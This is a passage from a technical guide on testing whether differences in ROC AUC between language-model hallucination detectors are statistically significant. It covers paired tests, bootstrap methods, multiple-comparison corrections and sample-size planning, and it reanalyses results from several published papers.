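The ROC AUCs are 0.75 and 0.917, so the gap is 0.167. The differences have a variance of 0.0208 among the hallucinated responses and 0.0370 among the correct ones. The variance of the gap is therefore 0.0208/3 + 0.0370/4 = 0.0162, and its standard error is 0.127. That gives z = 1.31 and p = 0.19. (Seven responses are far too few for the normal distribution to be accurate, but the arithmetic is the same for 7,000.)

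Working with differences takes account of the correlation r between the two results. The general formula is

Var(A − C) = SE(A)² + SE(C)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(C).

Here the two standard errors are 0.215 and 0.118, and r is 0.87 because both detectors have trouble with the same responses. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of 0.245 for the difference instead of 0.127. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software manual, warns that treating paired results as independent can hide a real difference. If two detectors scored different responses, as happens when they come from different papers, r is zero and the larger standard error is correct.

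DeLong's test applies to detectors that are already trained and fixed, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains. The test responses must be a random, independent sample that played no part in the training. The variance estimate then accounts for variation between test samples, but not between training sets. Responses to CoQA questions may not be fully independent, because the dataset has several questions about each passage and a difficult passage can affect all of them.

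### The paired bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates the same standard error by simulation. *pROC*, an open-source package for the statistics language R, does it as follows:

1. Draw a new test set from the original responses with replacement, keeping the numbers of hallucinated and correct responses the same.
2. Compute both detectors' ROC AUCs on this one set and take the difference.
3. Repeat 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the 2,000 differences is the standard error of the gap.
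4. Divide the original gap by this standard error to get z.

The bootstrap is paired because each resample uses the same responses for both detectors. Drawing separate resamples for each detector would lose the correlation between their AUCs. Another option is to take the middle 95% of the AUC differences as a confidence interval and check whether it contains zero.

The method is slower than DeLong's but more flexible. It also works for the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 0.1. For CoQA, a researcher can redraw whole passages with all their questions to account for the dependence between questions about the same passage.

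*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap to compare a baseline with a detector based on the model's confidence at the start of its answer. The p-value is the share of 1,000 resampled sets in which the baseline scored higher. It is one-sided, meaning it tests for a difference in only one direction, so doubling it makes it comparable with the two-sided values in most other papers.

### TOHA against maximum entropy on XSum

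Bazarova and colleagues report ROC AUCs of 0.66 for TOHA and 0.71 for maximum entropy with Mistral-7B on XSum. Without the individual scores, a reader can't run DeLong's test or a bootstrap, but can estimate how uncertain the gap is. For a test set with about 75 hallucinated and 112 correct summaries, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of 0.041 for TOHA and 0.040 for maximum entropy.

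The published values are averages over five splits of one pool, which multiplies the standard error by about 0.63, as calculated earlier.

| Correlation between the two ROC AUCs | Standard error of the gap, one test set | p | Standard error of the gap, mean of five splits | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.38 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.22 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

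On one test set, the gap would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.8. A correlation that high seems unlikely, since TOHA uses attention weights and maximum entropy uses token probabilities. For the average over five splits, significance depends on a correlation that the paper doesn't report. It also depends on rounding, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06. Maximum entropy is probably better than TOHA for these summaries, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish that.

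### Repeated splits and the Nadeau-Bengio correction

When a detector needs fitting, researchers often repeat the fitting and evaluation on several data splits and apply an ordinary paired t-test to the differences in AUC. That test wrongly treats the splits as independent.

Zeng and colleagues found this mistake in 204 of 210 biomedical studies from leading journals. They also simulated pairs of models with the same expected performance, so every significant result was a false alarm. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. The two most common tests, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test, gave false alarms about 19% of the time instead of 5%. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times, the rate rose to 77%.

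DeLong's test also gives too many false alarms if researchers apply it to the combined results of all the test parts. On one dataset, its false alarm rate was 21% after one round and 77% after 30, somewhat worse than the t-test's 13% and 72%. The test is valid on a single held-out test set, but the result then depends on one split.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. If d̄ is the average difference over k splits and s is the standard deviation of the k differences, the corrected statistic is

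t = d̄ / (s · √(1/k + n_test/n_train)),

with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The ordinary t-test has only 1/k under the root. With five splits and a 75/25 division, the corrected sum is 1/5 + 1/3 = 0.533 instead of 0.2, so the standard error is √(0.533/0.2) ≈ 1.6 times as large.

Suppose one detector's ROC AUC exceeds another's by 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.06 on five splits. The average lead is 0.05, with a standard deviation s of 0.029. The ordinary test gives t = 3.8 and p = 0.02, while the corrected one gives t = 2.3 and p = 0.08.

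Going from five splits to 100 lowers the corrected standard error only from 0.73s to 0.59s. The uncorrected standard error would fall to 0.1s, which explains why repeating the splits many times leads to more false findings that one detector is better.

The correction assumes that the correlation between the results of two splits equals the share of data held out for testing, here 0.25. This is about right for detectors that need no fitting, because their results are correlated only through overlapping test sets, but it is a guess for trained detectors. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the corrected test had a false alarm rate significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five-fold cross-validation and in 44% with ten-fold. In another set of simulations, the rate kept to 5%.

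Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP that estimates the correlation instead of assuming it. It repeatedly splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and runs cross-validation within each. SHARP controlled false alarms reliably and was at least as good at finding real differences as the other valid tests. But each detector has only half the data to learn from, which could put a classifier that needs a lot of data at a disadvantage. They consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small datasets.

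Both methods need the difference on each split, so readers can't apply them to a table that gives only a mean and a standard deviation for each detector.

### The Wilcoxon test across settings

In 2006, Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers over many datasets. The test takes the difference between the classifiers' scores on each dataset, ranks these differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the datasets on which the first classifier lost. If the classifiers were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so a very small sum is evidence that the first is better.

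Bazarova and colleagues applied the test to their 21 settings. With 21 differences, there are 2²¹ possible combinations of signs. If TOHA wins every time, the two-sided p-value is 2/2²¹ = 2⁻²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper reports this value for TOHA against HaloScope, LLM-Check, ReDeEP and semantic entropy. It is the smallest value the test can produce with 21 settings, and it means only that TOHA won all of them.

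SelfCheckGPT was the closest competitor by average rank, and the paper gives p = 0.0016. The following recomputation uses the rounded ROC AUCs in the paper's tables and leaves out ties.

| | One extra response for SelfCheckGPT | 20 extra responses |
|---|---|---|
| TOHA wins, losses, ties | 15, 4, 2 | 13, 7, 1 |
| TOHA's average lead | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| Sum of ranks where TOHA lost | 18.5 of 190 | 64 of 210 |
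| Recomputed p (normal approximation) | 0.002 | 0.13 |

TOHA is significantly better than SelfCheckGPT when SelfCheckGPT is limited to one extra response. The paper describes TOHA as still superior when SelfCheckGPT uses 20, and TOHA does win more often, but the paper reports no significance test for that comparison, so the lead could be due to chance.

The p-value of 0.002 overstates the certainty of even the first result, because the Wilcoxon test assumes independent differences and the 21 settings reuse five models and five datasets. All five CoQA settings draw on the same collection of passages, and TOHA's advantage on SQuAD counts five times. One cautious remedy is to average over the models, so that each dataset counts once.

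| Dataset | TOHA's average lead, one extra response | TOHA's average lead, 20 extra responses |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| RAGTruth news summaries | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| CoQA | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| XSum | 0.01 | −0.02 |

With one extra response, TOHA leads on all five datasets. But with five differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.06, so no detector could reach significance this way. This test is probably too strict, because five language models provide more information than one. The evidence is equivalent to somewhere between five and 21 independent results, but the paper's p-values are calculated as if there were 21.

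### Nine detectors, 36 pairs

Nine detectors form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and the tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would find 1.8 false differences on average, with an 84% chance of at least one.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, whether or not the tests are independent. For 36 tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 0.05/35, and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

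Of the 36 p-values that Bazarova and colleagues report, 24 are below 0.05, and 14 of these remain significant after the correction. The comparison of TOHA with SelfCheckGPT is among the last to pass, at a threshold of 0.05/23 = 0.0022. The comparison of SelfCheckGPT with semantic entropy has p = 0.02 and does not pass. The correction is valid only if each p-value is right, so it can't fix errors caused by the overlap between settings.

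Many papers don't correct for multiple comparisons. *The First Token Knows* compares its detector with three baselines on two datasets and three models, and 13 of the 18 tests are significant. Applying Holm's correction to the published p-values leaves nine. Six of those are against the weakest baseline and the other three are on PopQA, so the detector's lead over the two stronger baselines on TriviaQA is no longer significant for any model. Cherif reports four of eight comparisons as significant because their 95% bootstrap intervals exclude zero, a rule that doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons.

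Researchers can defensibly leave exploratory results uncorrected if they disclose this. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of why detection performance varies between language models, names one primary result and labels the rest exploratory and uncorrected. Researchers who care only about their own new detector can also reduce the number of tests from 36 pairs to eight comparisons with the baselines, provided they decide to do so before seeing the results.

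### Better than chance is not better than a rival

Some papers test each detector separately against a ROC AUC of 0.5, as Pawar and colleagues did with the Mann-Whitney test. On a set of finance and law questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini, their TopK detector, which measures token uncertainty across several samples, scored 0.735, and one of their stacked classifiers scored 0.746. Both had p < 0.0001, so both carry information about hallucinations. These p-values are not evidence that either detector is better than the other, and the gap of 0.011 is small compared with the intervals, which extend about 0.08 on either side of each score.

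It is also a mistake to rank one detector above another because only the first differs significantly from chance. On HotpotQA, von Neumann entropy does (AUC 0.625, p = 0.02) and the same stacked classifier doesn't (0.597, p = 0.07), but 0.597 is well inside the interval for von Neumann entropy (0.51 to 0.73). Only a test of the difference between the two AUCs could show whether one outperforms the other.

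The Mann-Whitney test is usually two-sided, so a detector can also be significantly worse than chance, as four of the detectors Pawar and colleagues tested were on SQuAD. They call these tests exploratory and conclude that no method is clearly superior on any single dataset.

Another way to test against chance is to shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled ROC AUC is at least as high as the real one. If that happens b times in B shuffles, *The Detectability Gap* calculates the p-value as (b + 1)/(B + 1), which can never be zero. Its 2,000 shuffles allow a p-value as low as 0.0005. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only 30 times, so this formula couldn't give a p-value below 0.03, which is too coarse for comparing 22 detectors.

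### When a test finds no difference

A high p-value can mean that two detectors are equally good or that the study was too small to tell them apart. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), which tested detectors on small language models, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. On 200 TriviaQA questions, a simple word-overlap baseline scored 0.836 with Llama-3.2-3B, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.723. The paper calls the baseline "statistically tied" with the sampling-based detectors because it falls within the 95% interval of at least one of them. But the model answered only 12 questions correctly, so the intervals are very wide, and smaller studies produce more ties under this rule because their intervals are wider.

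TOHA's transfer tests were too small to rule out a fall to chance level on RAGTruth's news summaries, and they are not much more informative on XSum. The lowest p-value was 0.134, for heads chosen on CoQA and tested on XSum. If both sets of five runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, as TOHA has on XSum, that p-value corresponds to a change in ROC AUC of about 0.05. If the change was a drop, the 90% confidence interval extends from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 0.11, which would take TOHA from 0.66 to 0.55, close to chance.

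An equivalence test assumes that two detectors differ by at least a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets this margin as the largest difference in AUC that wouldn't matter in practice, for example 0.02. One one-sided test then checks whether the difference is below +0.02, and another checks whether it is above −0.02. The researcher can call the detectors equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval of the difference lies entirely between −0.02 and +0.02.

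TOHA's transfer tests could not have passed even with a generous margin of 0.05. With five runs on each side and the same standard deviation, the 90% interval extends 0.06 above and below the difference between the two averages, so it would exceed the margin even if the averages were identical.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison on RAGTruth comes closer. SAPLMA scored 0.465 and their probe scored 0.471, with p = 0.82. If this came from an ordinary z-test, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly −0.04 to 0.05. That rules out a large difference but not one of 0.03, which papers often present as progress.

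Showing that two detectors' AUCs are within 0.02 of each other takes far more data. For two detectors like TOHA and maximum entropy on XSum, with a correlation of 0.5 and no true difference in AUC, a study would need about 6,600 test summaries to have an 80% chance of showing this. The dataset built for Mistral-7B has 749.

### Tuning one detector and not the others

A significance test compares two detectors as they were configured. If the researchers spent a month improving one and ran the other with its default settings, a small p-value shows that the tuned version of the first beats the untuned version of the second. More test data would strengthen the evidence for that result, but would not show which detector is better when both are tuned equally.

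TOHA keeps the number of attention heads that gives the highest ROC AUC on its 100 labelled responses. Bazarova and colleagues used layer 16 of every model for EigenScore, because earlier work had found middle layers the most informative. They could have used the same 100 labels to choose EigenScore's best layer for each model and dataset, and to decide when to reverse a detector's score. Reversing ReDeEP's score on CoQA with Qwen2.5-7B would have raised its ROC AUC from 0.37 to 0.63, still well below TOHA's 0.79, so the winner there would not have changed. Nobody has reported how much choosing the layer this way would have helped EigenScore.

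A fair comparison uses the same labelled responses for every detector, tries a similar number of settings for each, and chooses those settings without using the test responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave SAPLMA, a method from 2023, more tuning than their own probe in one respect. They fixed their probe's layers before seeing any results, but chose SAPLMA's layer by cross-validation on the training data. SAPLMA then nearly matched the new probe on HaluBench and scored higher on TruthfulQA.

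## Planning a comparison and checking a published one

A single XSum test set for Mistral-7B, with about 75 hallucinated and 112 correct summaries, gives roughly a one-in-four chance that a true gap of 0.05 in ROC AUC will be statistically significant. Researchers can calculate this chance before they generate any responses. Readers can make similar calculations for a published table, even if it doesn't list the size of the test sets.

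### How many responses a comparison needs

Suppose two detectors have ROC AUCs near 0.75, their results have a correlation r of 0.5, and the smallest gap that matters is 0.03. For large test sets, the Hanley-McNeil formula simplifies to

Var(ROC AUC) ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/m + (Q₁ − A²)/n,

with m hallucinated and n correct responses. For A = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625, so the two numerators are 0.038 for the correct responses and 0.080 for the hallucinated ones. With N responses in each class, the variance is 0.118/N. The variance of the gap is 2(1 − r) times as large, which for r = 0.5 is again 0.118/N.

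A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. Chance can make the observed gap smaller than the true one, but in 80% of studies it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors too small. For 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result), the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

N = 2.80² × 0.118 / 0.03² ≈ 1,030.

So the study needs about 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct responses. The same calculation for other gaps and correlations gives these numbers per class:

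| True gap | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,600 | 2,300 | 930 |
| 0.03 | 2,060 | 1,030 | 410 |
| 0.05 | 740 | 370 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 185 | 93 | 37 |

To find a gap of 0.03 between detectors with ROC AUCs near 0.90, a study needs only about 440 responses per class, because ROC AUC estimates vary less near 1. Unequal classes raise the total number of responses needed, from 2,060 to about 7,400 if only 10% are hallucinated.

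Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues collected more hallucinations without altering any responses by keeping only questions on which a commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. Across three models, 35% of the responses to these questions were hallucinated. But the commercial model's correct answers in such a set are also unusually worded, so a detector's ROC AUC may differ from its value on ordinary questions.

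Labelling errors also raise the number of responses needed. Flipping 10% of the labels at random in balanced classes shrinks a 0.03 gap between two ROC AUCs to 0.024 and lowers both ROC AUCs to about 0.70. The study then needs about 1,800 responses per class.

The correlation is the hardest input to guess. It is the correlation between the two ROC AUCs, not between the detectors' scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (Hanley and McNeil, 1983) has a table for converting one into the other. MedCalc's sample-size calculator requires a correlation for each class. *Sample size calculation for comparing two ROC curves* (Jung, 2024) gives a simple formula for a test that doesn't assume a particular score distribution.

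A pilot study avoids the need to guess. If 100 responses per class give a standard error of 0.034 for the gap, the full study needs (2.80 × 0.034/0.03)² ≈ 10 times as many. The pROC software can do this calculation from two pilot ROC curves (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025, *Package {pROC}*).

Two detectors rank in the opposite order in *OpenHalDet*'s small timing experiment and its full evaluation. For the timing experiment, Li and colleagues used up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, which leaves at most 20 for testing. SAR, a detector that weights sampled answers by their similarity to each other, has an average ROC AUC of 0.848 in the timing table, and SAPLMA has 0.583. In the full evaluation of the same language model on the same datasets, SAPLMA is slightly ahead, 0.725 to 0.704. SAPLMA also had far fewer training examples in the timing runs, so the small test sets are only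 part of the reason for the reversal.

### Dividing a fixed budget

For a claim about one dataset, most of the generation budget should usually go to test responses, since sampling more extra answers for each response leaves room for fewer responses. With five extra answers each, 12,000 generations cover 2,000 test responses, enough to detect an AUC gap of 0.03 if the classes are balanced. With 20 extra answers each, they cover only 571, and the smallest detectable gap rises to 0.057.

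SelfCheckGPT is a better detector with 20 extra answers than with one, so the number of extra answers is also part of the detector's definition. It makes sense to set this number to what a user could generate in practice and use the remaining compute for test responses. Every sampling-based detector can then reuse the same answers, which saves most of the computing time.

Repeated training is worthwhile only for detectors that need fitting. HaloScope's ROC AUC on SQuAD had a standard deviation of 0.07 over Bazarova and colleagues' five splits. Test-item noise alone would give about 0.023, which leaves √(0.07² − 0.023²) ≈ 0.066 for fitting. Averaging five independent fits on one test set would reduce the total error from 0.07 to 0.037, and 20 fits would reduce it to 0.027. This takes little compute if the hidden states are already saved. But the average describes the training method, so someone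 who plans to deploy one fitted classifier has to test that classifier.

Once the test set is large, adding judge models can help more than adding responses. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a single judge could contribute a standard deviation of up to 0.04, while test-item noise with 1,000 responses per class is only 0.011. Part of the judge's effect cancels when two detectors are scored against the same labels, so extra judges help a comparison less than these figures suggest.

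A claim about datasets in general needs many datasets. TOHA's average lead over SelfCheckGPT with one extra response was between 0.01 and 0.21 on five datasets, a standard deviation of 0.082. If leads vary this much, 12,000 labelled responses in balanced classes could be divided as follows:

| Datasets | Responses per dataset | Standard error of the average lead | Smallest gap detectable on one dataset |
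|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 24 | 500 | 0.017 | 0.061 |

Using more datasets makes the estimate of the average lead more precise but weakens the evidence about each dataset. The calculation treats the datasets as a random sample of those the claim covers, which they rarely are in practice.

### Running the study

1. **Write down the claim.** It should name the language model, the datasets, the detectors, the smallest gap that matters and the statistical test. "TOHA has a higher ROC AUC than SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples on Mistral-7B's XSum summaries" is specific enough to test.
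2. **Fix the label rule.** This includes what to do with refusals and unclear responses. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that disagreement between judges can identify problematic questions to exclude. But excluding them also removes hard cases, so the results should appear both with and without them.
3. **Choose the datasets before seeing any scores.** Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues consider two properties essential: hallucinations that arose naturally and test labels that people have verified. Their fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had been told to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of natural mistakes.
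4. **Fix the direction of every score.** Use the detector's definition or, if that leaves it open, separate validation data.
5. **Give all detectors the same resources.** They should get the same labelled responses, a similar number of settings to try, and the same sampled answers. The baselines should include response length, which Janiak and colleagues found can rival complex detectors, and a plain judge prompt, which was competitive in Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues' tests.
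6. **Save every score with its response, label and an identifier.** The identifier matters because pROC treats two ROC curves as paired if their lists of labels match. Two files sorted by label would pass this check even if the responses within each class were in a different order, and the paired test would then be wrong.
7. **Run the planned test on the test set.** For a bootstrap, Robin and colleagues recommend 10,000 resamples, because in their experience 2,000 give a good estimate of only the first significant digit.
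8. **Report the results in full.** Readers need the number of hallucinated and correct responses in each setting, a paired confidence interval for each gap, and the result for every dataset, including those where the new detector lost. Any analysis added later should be labelled exploratory.

### Inferring the size of a test set

Li and colleagues report total test sizes for seven datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, but not how many responses were hallucinated or correct. Readers can infer some of these counts because ROC AUC is the share of pairs, each with one hallucinated and one correct response, that the detector ranks in the right order. With m hallucinated and n correct responses, it changes in steps of 1/(mn), or half that if pairs tie. The per-dataset table gives percentages to two decimals, which is precise enough to show these steps in small test sets.

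The scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA seem to rest on only 64 pairs. They include 96.88, 95.31, 82.81 and 72.66, which correspond to 62, 61, 53 and 46.5 correctly ordered pairs. An arbitrary percentage with two decimals has only about a 1 in 78 chance of matching a whole or half number of pairs out of 64 after rounding, so all 17 scores are very unlikely to fit by accident.

The two class counts could be 8 and 8, 4 and 16, 2 and 32, or 1 and 64. Even with 8 and 8, a score of 0.625 would have a standard error of about 0.14. That error alone would give a mean over 17 datasets a standard error of about 0.008, which is larger than some of the gaps between leading detectors.

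On HumanEval, Qwen3-8B's scores fit 242 pairs, which could be 11 × 22, 2 × 121 or 1 × 242. The benchmark's appendix gives 33 test responses for Llama-3.2-3B on this dataset, and only 11 and 22 add up to 33. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fit 230 pairs, or 10 × 23, which also adds up to 33 and supports the method. With 11 and 22 responses, a ROC AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.09 or 0.10, depending on which class is smaller. For Qwen3-8B, Self-evaluation leads EigenScore by 0.746 to 0.731, a difference of three and a half pairs.

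The SVAMP results, on simple arithmetic problems, look even less reliable. All 17 scores for Qwen3-8B are consistent with 402 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The model most likely got 3 problems wrong and 134 right, since the total of 137 is close to the 140 test responses listed for Llama-3.2-3B. HaloScope ranks first here with 0.805, while its other results with this model are all below 0.63. With only 3 wrong answers, the standard error of its score would be about 0.15.

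These counts are inferences that could be checked against the saved labels. The method fails when a test set has many thousands of pairs, because the steps between possible AUC values are then smaller than the rounding. Rounding to two decimals, as in 0.89, hides the steps in all but the smallest test sets.

### When no score is below 0.5

Li and colleagues set the direction of each score on the full test set, which keeps the AUC of weak detectors from falling below 0.50. About half of all uninformative detectors should fall below that value, but with Qwen3-14B on XSum, none of the benchmark's 17 detectors does, and 11 have an AUC between 0.50 and 0.55.

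Choosing the better direction replaces a ROC AUC of A with the larger of A and 1 − A. A detector that is clearly better than chance is hardly affected, because its score would almost never fall below 0.5. A useless detector gains about 0.8 standard errors on average:

| Responses in the two classes | Average for random scores in the better direction | Value that about 5% of random detectors reach |
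|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 11 and 22, as inferred for HumanEval | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 8 and 8, as may be the case for HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3 and 134, as inferred for SVAMP | 0.64 | 0.83 |

So about 7% of random detectors would reach HaloScope's winning score of 0.805 on SVAMP, and the table has 17 detectors. On HotpotQA, 14 of the 17 scores for Qwen3-8B are below 0.73, a level that a random detector could easily reach with so few responses.

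The choice can also change a ranking. If one detector has a ROC AUC of 0.42 and another has 0.55, reversing the first detector's scores gives it 0.58 and puts it ahead. A user would need labelled responses to know that the scores should be reversed, and would need them for each new dataset if the detector's best direction changes between datasets.

Software can introduce the same bias without the researcher noticing. By default, pROC compares the median scores of the two classes and sets the direction accordingly. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* warn that randomised data will then give a ROC AUC above 0.5 on average, and advise setting the direction explicitly when resampling. OpenHalDet could have chosen directions on the 20% of each dataset it reserves for validation. Its code uses training labels to orient two detectors, CCS and HaloScope, but the final evaluation then applies the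 same test-set rule to every detector.

### Two detectors with the same scores

Identical values in two rows are another warning sign. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have the same values on 13 of 17 datasets. On RAGTruth, the values are 68.97 and 69.87, which differ only by two swapped digits and could be a typing error.

The benchmark's fallback to the main response's token probabilities could explain the matches, but the sampled answers' probabilities must have been available when SAR ran. Without them, Li and colleagues' implementation of SAR gives every response a score of 0.5, which would produce a ROC AUC of exactly 50. SAR has other values on all 13 datasets, including 60.95 on CoQA. The two detectors may have run on different versions of the saved data, or somebody may have copied the values by mistake.

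Either way, the matching rows shouldn't count as independent results from two detectors. The average for length-normalised entropy over all 17 datasets may also combine two different methods.

### Checklist for a published comparison

| If the paper doesn't report | Readers can't conclude |
|---|---|
| The number of hallucinated and correct test responses | That a gap is larger than test-item noise |
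| The label rule and its agreement with human labels | That the leading detector finds hallucinations rather than, for example, long answers |
| How it set the direction of each score | That a score slightly above 0.5 is better than chance |
| A paired interval or test for the gap | That the leader would also lead on new responses |
| Results from repeated fitting, for trained detectors | That the lead would survive retraining |
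| The tuning and sampled answers each detector received | That the method is better, rather than better resourced |
| Scores for response length and a text-only baseline | That the detector uses anything beyond length or wording |
| The result for every dataset it tested | That the lead extends beyond the datasets shown |
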